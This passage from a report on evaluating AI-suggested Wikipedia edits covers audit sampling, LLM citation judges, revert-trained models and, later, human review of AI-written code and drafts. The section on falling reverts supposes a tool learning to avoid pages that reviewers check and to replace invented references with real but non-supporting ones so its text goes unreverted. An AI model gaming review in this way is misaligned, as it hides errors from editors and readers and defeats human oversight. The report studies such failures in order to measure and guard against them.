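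Taking this too far makes the estimate less reliable. If the judges checked only 20 edits on the busier pages, each faulty one would represent 75 edits, and a single unlucky draw could change the result by almost four percentage points.

Recent edits also need a larger sample. If the developers updated the model last month and only 300 of the standing edits come from the new version, a simple random sample of 200 will contain about 32 of them, with perhaps two faults, which is too few to judge the new version. The team can instead check 100 of the 300 and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Edits still inside the observation window should form their own group.

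An audit can also give each edit a different chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. The system is more likely to select items that many people have viewed or that a model scores as risky. It then weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 50 chance counts ten times as much as one with a 1 in 5 chance. Every item has at least a small chance of selection, even if the model gives it a low risk score.

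Pinterest measures the share of views that go to bad content rather than the share of items that are bad. An evaluator could do the same for Wikipedia by weighting each faulty edit by its page's views. That would show how often readers see a tool's errors, but errors on rarely viewed pages would count for very little.

### Edits where a model and the editors disagree

*ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) presents a web tool of the same name that helps Wikipedia editors find edits worth checking when they audit ORES, the system that scores edits for likely damage. The tool covers 35.6 million non-bot edits to English Wikipedia from 2019. Users first filter the edits, for example to those by newcomers, and then choose between two kinds of disagreement. "Unexpected reverts" are edits that ORES scored as harmless but editors reverted, and "unexpected consensus" edits are those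 that ORES scored as damaging but nobody reverted within a year. Users inspect the edits one by one, record whether they would revert each, and can discuss any patterns with the developers.

An evaluator of AI suggestions could search the unexpected reverts for non-error reverts and the unexpected consensus for missed errors. Levonian and colleagues expected these lists to contain a much higher share of the model's mistakes than a random sample would, but they reported no completed audits or user study. ORES may also miss the errors that matter most here, such as misreported sources in a fluent paragraph. If it gave such a paragraph a low damage score and nobody reverted the edit, the paragraph would appear in neither list.

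A list of disagreements can't provide an error rate by itself. Suppose a model marks 100 of the 1,900 standing edits as suspicious, and the judges check 50 of these and find 30 faulty. They need fewer than two checks to find each fault, compared with about 17 in the random sample. The 100 suspicious edits then contain about 60 faulty ones, but the judges still don't know how many of the other 1,800 are faulty. If 1% are, the standing edits contain about 78 errors in total, and if 6% are, they contain about 168.

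The solution is to check some of the unsuspicious edits too. If the judges find 3 faulty edits in a random sample of 100, that implies 54 among the 1,800, and the total is again 114. This estimate is about as precise as the original one but takes 50 fewer checks.

A commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* suggests searching reverted edits for claims that fail verification. This is a sensible way to collect examples for testing a model, but it has the same limitation, as do Wiki Education's checks of text that its AI detector has flagged.

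### Wikibench and shared judgments

Editors can also judge edits together. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that lets editors label edits during their normal patrolling. Editors record whether an edit is damaging and whether its author acted in good faith, and can mark a label as low-confidence or add a note. Each edit has a page showing everyone's labels and a talk page. The editors also agree on a shared label, which anyone can change and which doesn't have to match the majority.

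In a one-week trial on English Wikipedia, 12 editors used Wikibench to collect and label 757 edits. At least two people labelled 79% of the edits added while all the participants were active. Five other editors then discussed 33 edits on which Wikibench's shared labels differed from those in an older system, where one person judges each edit alone. These five did not know how the edits had been labelled, and they mostly agreed with Wikibench. The test was small, but it supports letting judges discuss difficult cases.

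Discussion sometimes revealed faults that a single judge would have missed. One participant saw nothing wrong with adding a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee product until another participant, from Singapore, noted that the picture showed a company logo and violated copyright.

The participants also rewrote the definition of a damaging edit after arguing over an edit that added links to an already overlinked article. Under the new wording, an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse isn't damaging, and judges shouldn't compare an edit with other edits its author could have made. This would greatly affect an audit of Add a link, because many correct but unnecessary links would count as sound. An audit team should settle the definition during a practice round, because changing it halfway through the audit would make earlier verdicts inconsistent with later ones.

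Kuo and colleagues then used the labels to compare ORES with Revert-Risk, a newer model trained on past reverts. Given a random damaging edit and a random harmless one, ORES would rate the damaging edit as riskier 84% of the time, and Revert-Risk would do so 79% of the time. The Foundation's developers, judging by reverts, had found Revert-Risk better in almost all scenarios. Which model looked better therefore depended on whether they were judged against reverts or editors' considered judgments.

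Editors labelled 61% of the 757 edits as damaging, but that isn't an error rate for Wikipedia, because they had mostly chosen the edits while looking for vandalism. They added a warning that the dataset was not a representative sample. A team could still use Wikibench for an audit by loading a random sample into it. The team would need to hide the change tags, and to hide other people's labels until each judge had answered. One participant worried that "small guys" would follow the "big guys" when they could see who had labelled what.

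### Using AI judges for part of the audit

Checking citations takes most of the time in an audit of AI-written text, and a language model could do this work. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources from a long report, after altering about 60% of the cited claims. The models rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of those changed to mean the opposite. However, they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the source did support, depending on the model.

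A small test reported on Wikimedia Phabricator shows how this can happen. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, checked 37 statements and was good at recognising unsupported ones but too strict with supported ones. In two cases, the date was missing from the text that a program had extracted from the source. In two others, the model marked the statement down for lacking evidence of a minor detail, such as Sabrina Carpenter being American, which an editor would probably let pass.

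False alarms matter a great deal when most edits are sound. According to Alaexis, the volunteer tool catches about 70% of unsupported citations and wrongly objects to fewer than 15% of good ones. Suppose each of the 1,900 standing edits has one citation and the false alarm rate is exactly 15%:

| Standing edits | AI objects | AI doesn't object |
|---|---|---|
| 114 faulty | 80 | 34 |
| 1,786 sound | 268 | 1,518 |
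| All 1,900 | 348 | 1,552 |

The AI would object to 18.3% of the edits, although only 6% are faulty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians developed for medical tests:

true error rate = (share the AI objects to − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of faults it catches − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.183 − 0.15) ÷ (0.70 − 0.15), or 6%. But the team has to know the AI's own error rates very accurately. Assuming a false alarm rate of 13% would give a corrected figure of 9.3%, and assuming 17% would give 2.5%. If the team used its 200 human-checked standing edits only to measure the AI's error rates, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval of nearly 10 points either way for the share of standing edits with faults. Counting the faults people found in those 200 edits would give an interval of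 about 3 points either way.

The AI's error rates also have to be measured on edits similar to those it will judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the human-checked examples and the material under evaluation can introduce bias that the paper's own diagnostics wouldn't detect. Deliberately altered claims, like those in Leung and colleagues' test, may be easier or harder to recognise than the mistakes a particular suggestion tool makes.

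It is safer to use the AI to sort the edits and have people judge them. They could check a random 100 of the 348 edits the AI objects to and a random 100 of the other 1,552, then weight the two groups by size. They would find about 25 faulty edits, compared with 12 in a simple random sample of 200, which would give the developers more examples to learn from. The confidence interval for the error rate would also be about a sixth narrower. With an AI that caught 90% of faults and had a false alarm rate of 5%, the interval would be about half as wide as with the simple random sample. If the AI is worse than expected, the estimate will be less precise but not biased.

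The newest models in these tests date from early 2026, and current ones may well be less strict. But even a better model can't check a source it has no access to. In the Phabricator sample, almost half of the citations couldn't be checked automatically, mostly because they had no web address, the site blocked the program or the text was behind a paywall. Edits with such citations need to go in a separate group for people to check.

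People also have to settle the hard cases. Leung and colleagues created their reference labels with six models and a human reviewer, who decided whenever the models disagreed. On the 115 disputed questions about whether a source supported a claim, individual models matched the reviewer only 43% to 67% of the time.

An AI can also save the judge time by quoting the passage that seems most relevant. Wiki Education already asks its participants to do something similar when its detector flags their text. They have to quote the paragraph that supports each claim before the text can return to Wikipedia. In an audit, the judge should see the AI's quotation but not its verdict, and should search the rest of the source before deciding that a claim has no support.

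## Letting the suggestion system learn from reverts

Developers can use reverts to change what a tool suggests, as well as to judge it. Add a link doesn't yet learn from reverts. When a newcomer declines a suggested link, the system stops showing that suggestion, but it still counts a published link as a success after another editor reverts it. As a result, one editor had to remove a link to the same wrong hockey association from the article on Cecil Duncan three times. The editor had seen the mistake in other articles too, according to the 2026 Wikimedia Phabricator task *When a Link Suggestion is reverted*.

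*A Multilingual Entity Linking System for Wikipedia with a Machine-in-the-Loop Approach* (2021), which introduced the model, predicted that volunteers' use of the tool would supply "active feedback" for evaluating the model continuously. But so far, the feedback that affects suggestions comes from newcomers, who know the least about linking.

### Blocking a suggestion or retraining the model

The suggestion system could use reverts in two ways. Once an editor reverts a link, the system could stop suggesting that link in that article. Reverted links could also serve as negative examples when training the model, and links that stay as positive ones, so that the model becomes less confident about suggestions like the reverted ones.

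Suppression is simple and would have saved the editor two of the three reverts on Cecil Duncan's article, but it wouldn't have helped with the other articles. Newcomers' rejections have the same limitation. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, an editor on Swedish Wikipedia complained in March 2025 about yet another suggestion to link "lika", an ordinary word meaning "equally", after declining it for several years. Presumably the tool kept finding the word in new articles.

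Suppression also does little damage when the revert was a mistake, because the tool loses one suggestion out of many thousands. The main risk comes from edits that contain several links, because a full revert doesn't show which link the system should block.

Retraining could prevent mistakes that nobody has made yet, if the model has the information it needs to recognise them. The 2021 paper calls its model "context and language agnostic", so it may be unable to tell an article about the 1940s from one about 1906. In that case, training it on the Cecil Duncan reverts would make it less confident about every link to the old association, including correct ones in articles about people who played in it.

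In August 2026 the task was still open, with medium priority and "TBD" under "Solution". According to Wikimedia Phabricator, retraining had long been laborious because staff had to update the models by hand for each language. The Wikimedia Foundation later retrained models for about 300 wikis, holding back a few that failed tests on past data. It has since moved the training to an automated pipeline (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Remove pipeline training code from research/mwaddlink*). This makes regular retraining more practical, but somebody still has to decide which reverts the model should learn from.

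For some complaints, a written rule works better than either remedy. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, links to countries caused most of the tool's violations of English Wikipedia's rule against overlinking. By January 2026, staff had finished removing country and continent names from the suggestions, without needing to collect thousands of reverts first. But a rule like this can't distinguish between two hockey associations with similar names.

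### Why ORES stopped relying on reverts

Wikimedia's *ORES* documentation describes two levels of support for judging edits. At the basic level, a wiki got a model called "reverted", which predicted whether editors would eventually revert an edit. Developers could build the model from the page history alone by assuming that editors revert damaging edits and keep the rest.

The documentation acknowledges that editors also revert edits for other reasons. At the advanced level, volunteers therefore labelled a sample of edits, and the developers trained two models on those labels. "Damaging" predicts whether an edit does harm, and "goodfaith" predicts whether its author meant well. Once a wiki had both models, the "reverted" model was no longer available there, according to CommunityData's *ORES*, a guide for researchers.

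The second question came from the patrollers, who wanted to respond very differently to vandals and to newcomers who had misunderstood a rule (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020, *ORES*). A revert looks the same in both cases. The labelling tool hid who had made each edit so that volunteers' opinions of the editor would influence them less.

Labels like these take a lot of work to produce. Some models need tens of thousands, and most of the labelled edits have nothing wrong with them. The published statistics for one English Wikipedia model cover 19,445 labelled edits, of which only 743 were damaging. Volunteers checking AI suggestions would find faults more often, but each check would take much longer if they had to open the sources.

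Better labels alone don't make a model fair. Soon after ORES launched, editors reported that it scored people without accounts too harshly. The developers then scored a set of test edits as if unregistered people or newcomers had made them all. One type of model flagged nearly every edit as damaging, while another could still separate good edits from bad ones. The same test would work for a suggestion tool. If changing only the account details changes a score greatly, the score depends mostly on who made the edit.

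An early planning task on Wikimedia Phabricator warned that a model trained on reverts would perpetuate existing biases, because reverting is subjective. It proposed training one model on edits from 2004 and another on edits from 2014, then comparing their predictions. A team could make the same comparison using reverts from before and after English Wikipedia's March 2026 rule on AI text. If both models scored the same set of older paragraphs and the newer model's scores were much higher, the difference would come from what reviewers now object to, since the text was identical.

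### The current revert-risk models

The Foundation has gone back to training its newer models on reverts, with more data and some cleaning. For *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues trained a single model for 47 languages on 8.6 million edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on about a million edits from the following week. Using reverts as labels let them cover far more languages than they could have with labels from volunteers.

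They left out edits by bots, new pages, and reverts that the next edit undid, because about half of the reverted edits in an edit war are attempts to repair the page. In the dispute over the word "heroic", this filter, as described, would remove the admirer's edit, but the newcomer's edit would apparently stay in with the label "reverted", even though the newcomer's wording won.

The table compares two versions of the new model, one with information about who made the edit and one without, to ORES and to a crude rule that predicts a revert whenever the editor is unregistered. The accuracy columns give the chance that a model rates a random reverted edit as riskier than a random unreverted one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the share of unregistered people's edits that a model flags, divided by the share it flags for registered people.

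| Model | Accuracy, all edits | Accuracy, unregistered people's edits | Ratio of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | 75% | 50% | n/a |
| ORES | 84% | 70% | 20.0 |
| New model without editor information | 84% | 78% | 3.1 |
| New model with editor information | 88% | 79% | 9.5 |

Information about the editor raises the model's accuracy by four points overall but by only one for edits by unregistered people. Whether the editor had an account was the most influential of the model's 137 features. The researchers chose the version with editor information, which predicts reverts 9.5 times as often for unregistered people as for registered ones. They judged its bias by comparing that ratio with the data, where editors reverted unregistered people 7.9 times as often. But that comparison treats every revert as deserved. If patrollers revert some sound edits because of who made them, 7.9 is already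 too high, and a model's predictions count as accurate when they reproduce the patrollers' prejudice.

The raw labels can be much noisier than they look. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) built a similar model for Wikidata. They removed self-reverts and all edits in edit wars, which together made up 57.7% of the edits labelled "reverted". Because the remaining labels could still be wrong, they also asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits. Excluding 245 edits the editor was unsure about, the new model again did better than ORES, with 93% accuracy compared with about 89%. Unclear cases may be less common in ordinary editing, because the sample deliberately included edits with every level of risk score. With revert labels alone, each unclear edit would have been labelled either "good" or "bad".

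A model can rank edits well and still be a poor filter for suggestions, because editors revert so few edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives results for a revert-risk model on edits from 2024 and 2025, with the threshold set so that the model flagged 15% of unreverted edits. On German Wikipedia, it flagged 80% of reverted edits. But only 18% of the edits it flagged had been reverted, so a tool that suppressed every flagged edit would lose about 4.5 unreverted edits for each reverted one. Some of those unreverted edits surely contain errors that editors missed, though probably not most of them. With the threshold again set to flag 15% of unreverted edits, the model caught 97% of reverted edits on Lithuanian Wikipedia and 30% on Malay Wikipedia.

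The simpler of the two Wikipedia models, which works in every language, uses the account's age and number of earlier edits. Its documentation, Wikimedia's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, warns of possible bias against new and unregistered editors, and recommends the 47-language model for edits by unregistered users where it is available. Neither model's score would be a good way to choose suggestions for newcomers, because the same link would get a riskier score when a newcomer accepted it than when a veteran did, and the tool could improve its average score by avoiding newcomers.

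Models can also learn from reverts that earlier models caused. Soon after ORES became available on Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer wrote PatruBOT, a bot that reverted any edit whose damage score exceeded a threshold. Halfaker and Geiger recount that the threshold was far too low. Editors collected the bot's mistakes on a public page and agreed that it should stop, and an administrator blocked it. A later bot, SeroBOT, does the same job with a stricter threshold.

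The good edits that PatruBOT removed still look like rejected edits in the page history. The 2023 training data left out edits made by bots, but that doesn't remove people's edits that a bot reverted. Automoderator also reverts edits based on revert-risk scores, and since November 2025 wikis have been able to choose which of the two models it uses, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. A team that trains on reverts should therefore exclude reverts made by software. It can't easily exclude reverts that a patroller made after seeing a flag, even though flags also make reverts more likely.

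### How reverts can fall without fewer errors

If developers retrain a suggestion tool each month to minimise reverts, the tool can learn to make better suggestions, or to make suggestions that reviewers are less likely to revert for some other reason. The revert data contains no information about which of these the developers wanted.

Here is an invented tool that produces 1,000 published edits a month. For simplicity, reviewers revert only faulty edits. The tool offers three kinds of suggestion, and retraining changes only how many of each kind it makes:

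| Kind of suggestion | Faulty | Reverted | Edits before | Edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial change, busy page | 10% | 6% | 600 | 100 |
| Substantial change, quiet page | 20% | 2% | 300 | 500 |
| Trivial change | 4% | 1% | 100 | 400 |

After retraining, reviewers revert 20 edits a month instead of 43, and the revert rate falls from 4.3% to 2.0%. But the tool makes 126 faulty edits, up from 124, and reviewers miss 106 of them, up from 81. It also makes only 490 correct substantial changes, down from 780.

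Nobody has reported this happening to Add a link, which wasn't learning from reverts in August 2026. But existing models show that patterns in reverts are easy to learn. One component of the 2023 model learned to predict a page's revert rate from its title alone. Patrollers can use that prediction to decide where to look, and a suggestion tool could use it to avoid the pages they check. In the Wikidata sample, editors reverted 11% of additions and 35% of removals, and pages about people had a revert rate 46% higher than other pages. A tool that followed those figures would favour additions over removals and avoid biographies. That would be a problem for Revise Tone, which often calls for deletions.

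If developers reward a model whenever a paragraph it wrote isn't reverted, it may also learn to replace invented references with real ones that don't support the text. Reviewers rarely notice this mismatch. The text would look more carefully researched but be no more accurate.

Once a tool learns from reverts, its revert rate is also weaker evidence of quality. If the tool was trained to lower that rate, a fall from 4.3% to 2.0% mostly confirms that the training did so, whereas the same fall in a tool that has never used revert data might reflect real improvement.

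### Safeguards and what they cost

The most important safeguard is a random audit that the developers don't use for training. In the invented example, if faults had fallen in proportion to reverts, the error rate would have dropped from 12.4% to about 5.8%. By the formula for trial sizes, detecting a drop that large takes about 300 audited edits from each version. At half an hour of judges' time per edit, the two samples take 300 hours of skilled work. The team also needs a fresh sample for each major update, because developers who keep adjusting the model to do well on the same edits will end up fitting it to them.

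Between audits, volunteers can look for patterns in the model's mistakes. When ORES came to Italian Wikipedia, editors there listed good edits it had wrongly flagged and sorted them by theme. Within hours they noticed that many involved the word "ha". The developers had put it on a list of informal words because it suggests laughter, but in Italian it means "has". This kind of review takes little effort and helps developers fix specific faults, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

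The system also needs to keep testing some of the suggestions it would suppress, or it will never collect evidence that it was wrong about them. Suppose the model suppresses 1,000 suggestions a month, and the team picks 50 at random and shows them to experienced volunteers. If 35 are right, about 70% of the suppressed suggestions were good, give or take 13 percentage points, and the model is suppressing far too many. Showing the 50 to newcomers in the ordinary tool would be easier, but some newcomers would publish the wrong ones and patrollers would have to clean up. Suggestions that a reviewer has already rejected for a clear reason, like the hockey association, don't need testing again.

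Developers can weight reverts by the reasons reviewers give. A revert with the summary "wrong association" could count as a full negative example, while one that objects only to AI text could be ignored when training the model for accuracy. If a survey of reviewers finds that half of the unexplained reverts involved a fault in the content, each unexplained revert could count as half a negative example. Someone has to classify the reasons and keep checking the classifications, and the weights will be wrong where reviewers cite a convenient rule instead of their real objection. Reviewers who know how the system works could also influence what it learns by wording their summaries strategically.

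The reason for a revert matters less when deciding whether to block a suggestion than when training the model. If two reviewers independently remove the same link from the same article, offering it a third time will waste someone's effort, even if the link is defensible. A team could therefore block a suggestion after repeated reverts of any kind, but train the model only on reverts that indicate a fault in the suggestion.

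Waiting before retraining gives editors time to restore good edits and find late errors. For models that predict reverts, the delay seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide a recommendation on the optimal retraining frequency for ML models* (2025) reports that precision falls by about 1% for each year the training data age, and recommends retraining at least once a year. The researchers tested this on one month of English Wikipedia edits and measured precision against reverts, so a model could keep its score while missing new kinds of error. A change in the rules or in the chatbots people use might also make old data outdated sooner.

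The bigger problem with waiting is that newcomers keep accepting suggestions that reviewers have already rejected. Blocking the exact suggestion immediately prevents much of this. The system could stop suggesting the hockey link in Cecil Duncan's article after the first revert, while the developers wait a few months and look at the other articles before deciding what the model should learn from the revert.

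## Using later reversals to check oversight of AI drafts elsewhere

Outside Wikipedia, people also approve AI drafts that somebody else may later undo. A developer accepts code that an AI wrote, a doctor signs a note that software drafted from a consultation, and a lawyer files a brief that a chatbot first drafted. If their organisation records what happens next, it can count reversals much as an evaluator counts reverts on Wikipedia.

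An organisation can use the count of later reversals to evaluate the AI's drafts, as the Wikimedia Foundation does, or to evaluate the people who approved them. To find out whether its human oversight works, it needs to evaluate the approvers, which requires more data.

### Grading the person who approved the draft

The approval failure rate is the share of approved drafts that someone reverses because of a fault within a stated time. It needs the same corrections as a revert rate, because recent approvals have had less time to fail, some reversals are unrelated to faults, and some faults go unnoticed.

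Reading the reversals instead of only counting them can greatly change the result. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests, which are accepted changes to shared code, from AI agents that write and submit code themselves. Within 30 days, 22.9% were followed by a fix that touched at least one of the same files. But when people and a language model compared the two changes, they found that only 4.5% of the pull requests had introduced a problem that the later fix corrected. Counting every nearby fix would have given a failure rate about five times as high.

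Even a perfectly measured reversal rate depends on the drafts an approver receives. In an invented example, two approvers each get 1,000 drafts. Approver A accepts everything unread. Approver B rejects 80% of the faulty drafts and approves all the sound ones. Later readers find half of the faults that get through.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts received | 20 | 200 |
| Faulty drafts stopped | 0 | 160 |
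| Drafts approved | 1,000 | 840 |
| Approved with a fault | 20 | 40 |
| Later reversed for a fault | 10 | 20 |
| Approval failure rate | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Approver A has the better rate but provides no oversight. The two approvers differ in the share of faulty drafts they stopped, and estimating that share requires an audit of both approved and rejected drafts.

The number of rejections is a poor substitute for this audit, because an approver who rejects many drafts may be careful or may just be clearing out duplicates. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 126, or 35.7%. Another 110 had a procedural cause, such as duplicating other work, and the remaining 117 had no visible reason.

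Assigning drafts to approvers at random would make the approvers' failure rates comparable, as long as later readers give the approved drafts equal attention. With the staff's agreement, a workplace can also put drafts with known faults in the approval queue. If somebody approves one, the workplace can withdraw it before it takes effect. This avoids the main objection to planting errors on Wikipedia, which is that readers see them.

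Scores for individual approvers will usually be too noisy to use. If an approver handles 50 drafts and the true failure rate is 2%, there is a 36% chance of no reversals and an 8% chance of three or more. Ranking colleagues this way would mostly reward luck. Comparing whole procedures, such as one reviewer against two, is more realistic.

### When a later reversal is informative

Five conditions largely determine how much an organisation can learn from later reversals:

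- **The undo is cheap and logged.** If reversing a draft takes a meeting or a form, people will work around a fault instead, and the record will stay clean.
- **Later reviewers are independent of the first approver.** People rarely go looking for their own mistakes, and a colleague who trusts the first signature may not check again.
- **Enough people look.** A draft that nobody reopens can't fail.
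- **The record shows which text came from AI.** Ideally it also keeps the draft as it was before the approver changed it.
- **The harm can wait for a correction.** A reversal can be an accurate sign of failure and still come too late for the person affected.

The table gives a rough verdict for each setting. The last two rows rest on reasoning, not on data about amendments.

| Setting | Cheap, logged undo | Independent reviewers | Enough people looking | Record of AI's part | Harm can wait |
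|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, tagged edits | Yes | Mostly | On busy pages | Yes | Usually |
| Software | Yes | Often not | In active projects | Partly | Depends on the program |
| Stack Overflow | Yes | Mostly | On popular posts | No | Usually |
| Community Notes | Yes | Yes, but often partisan | Often not | Yes | Often not |
| Grokipedia | No | No | On few pages | Partly | Usually |
| Medical notes | Rarely | Rarely | No | Varies | Often not |
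| Legal drafts | Varies | In disputes | Rarely | Varies | Often not |

### Software: twice as many changes, but no larger share of reverts

Software development is the closest match to Wikipedia, because version control keeps every change and a developer can undo one with a single command. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Developers also made more reverts, but the increase was slower than for pull requests, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the total.

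The researchers counted pull requests that undo earlier changes, not AI-authored pull requests that somebody later undid, so their results don't show that twice as much code went in with no loss of quality. They also found that AI-authored pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which means only that AI-labelled work rarely consists of undoing other work.

Rapid growth also lowers the figure, because a revert comes after the change it undoes. When output jumps, this month's reverts mostly concern last month's smaller batch. Faults that developers fix without reverting the change aren't counted either. At April 2026 usage levels, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The company's data can't show whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code.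 In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, though He and colleagues had no file-level data to show whether a fix concerned the same code.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's total output had roughly tripled, so these percentages imply that about four times as many pull requests as before went through without a human comment.

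A flat reversal rate is compatible with both stable quality and weaker oversight. The invented figures below are for 1,000 drafts in each case:

| | Before | Better drafts, thinner review | Same drafts, thinner review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| Stopped by the approver | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Approved with a fault | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Later reversed | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Faults still in place | 15 | 15 | 45 |
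| Approval failure rate | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the last column, later readers find a quarter of the approved faults instead of half. This drop is plausible because the people who would notice a fault later are often the same overworked reviewers. At the company, the load per reviewer had doubled.

He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company could learn more by linking each revert to the pull request it undid and to whoever approved that pull request. It could also give a random sample of approved changes a second, thorough review, then compare the faults found in changes from early 2025 with those in changes from 2026.

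### How much review AI-written code gets

Thin review extends beyond one company. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human pull requests in the same public projects. Most of the AI-generated ones had no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. When people took part, they were often giving the agent further instructions, so counting human comments overstates how much people independently checked the work.

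*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for human-only work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so it may come from a minority of heavy users. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

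An approval failure rate has no clear meaning for a change that only its author looked at. Evaluators should report these changes separately so that the rate doesn't mix failed reviews with cases where no review took place.

### Following the AI's code after approval

Several researchers have tracked the AI-written code itself, and they disagree. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts in the 90 days after a merge, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for verified fixes within 30 days. For two of the agents, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin, the results point in opposite directions:

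| | Reverted within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

Codex looks better when judged by reverts and worse when judged by fixes. Both results could be right if developers tend to fix Codex's mistakes and revert Devin's. The studies also covered different sets of projects and used very different detection methods. Kraishan searched for revert-style messages on the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses rewrites without such a message and, as described, could also count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file.

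Comparing agents with people needs the same care. Kraishan found a revert rate of 11.5% for human pull requests. Pooling all five agents in the study gives a lower rate, about 7.7%, but Codex supplied three-quarters of the pooled total, and the agents' pull requests came from many projects that had no human sample. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same projects and found the reverse, with the odds of a verified fix 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval: 1.10 to 2.39).

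A third approach is to follow individual lines of code until somebody changes them. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), Xia and Miller found that AI-written lines lasted about as long as human ones but needed more corrections. Popescu and colleagues had found that human lines lasted longer. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how far such conclusions depend on method. They ran 88 versions of the analysis on 854,139 lines from 215 projects, varying choices such as what counts as a change and whether to compare code only within the same project.

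Code written by agents that a person supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code, and the method affected only the size of the difference. For Devin, which works with more autonomy, the result depended on the method. Of 22 analyses across projects, 15 showed Devin's code being changed sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when they accounted for one commit often changing many lines in a project at once. No analysis within projects found a difference.

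The reasons identified for changes also depended on the method used to classify them. Language models' labels matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other (kappa of 0.69 to 0.72), while keyword rules did much worse (0.38). People appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code only when the keyword rules were used.

In software especially, a later fix may not be an independent check on the original work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that in 69.6% of verified fixes to an agent's work, the same agent had submitted the fix. An agent that returns to its own code may overlook the same things again. But a person may have spotted the fault and told the agent to fix it, and the name on the fix doesn't show who noticed the fault. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later changes to AI-written code, but that count includes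 all changes, not just fixes. A team that wants to use fixes to check oversight should record who reported each fault.

These studies mostly cover agents from the first half of 2025. Current agents are far more capable, so the studies' lessons about measurement will probably apply to them better than the reported rates will.

### Stack Overflow: two approvals before publication

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers. People with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can suggest edits to other people's posts, but an edit appears only after two reviewers approve it, and two rejections discard it. This makes the approver's role much clearer than on Wikipedia, where the newcomer who accepts an AI suggestion also publishes it.

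*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.9 million suggested edits made up to May 2023. Reviewers accepted 84.33% of them. That rate excludes 147,453 rejections, about a fifth of all rejections, that happened only because someone else had edited the post at the same time.

The researchers read 690 of the remaining rejected edits and found that 35.94% changed only minor formatting and 25.51% were potentially harmful, for example because they broke code or added spam. Reviewers therefore rejected about 4% of all suggested edits for something potentially harmful, about a quarter of the nearly 16% they rejected overall.

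These figures cover only the edits that reviewers rejected. To compute an approval failure rate, an evaluator would have to find which of the 3.3 million accepted edits were later rolled back. Shanto and colleagues treat rollbacks as a separate subject, but the site's revision history contains the accepted edits and the later versions of each post, so the methods for finding reverts on Wikipedia should work. The evaluator would also have to read the reasons for the rollbacks, since a post's author may restore the old wording as a matter of taste. Shanto and colleagues also cite earlier research that found rollback decisions were sometimes inconsistent.

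Requiring two approvals helps less than it might seem. If each reviewer wrongly approves 30% of faulty edits and they judge independently, about 22% of faulty edits will get two approvals before they get two rejections. The actual figure is likely to be higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same subtle faults.

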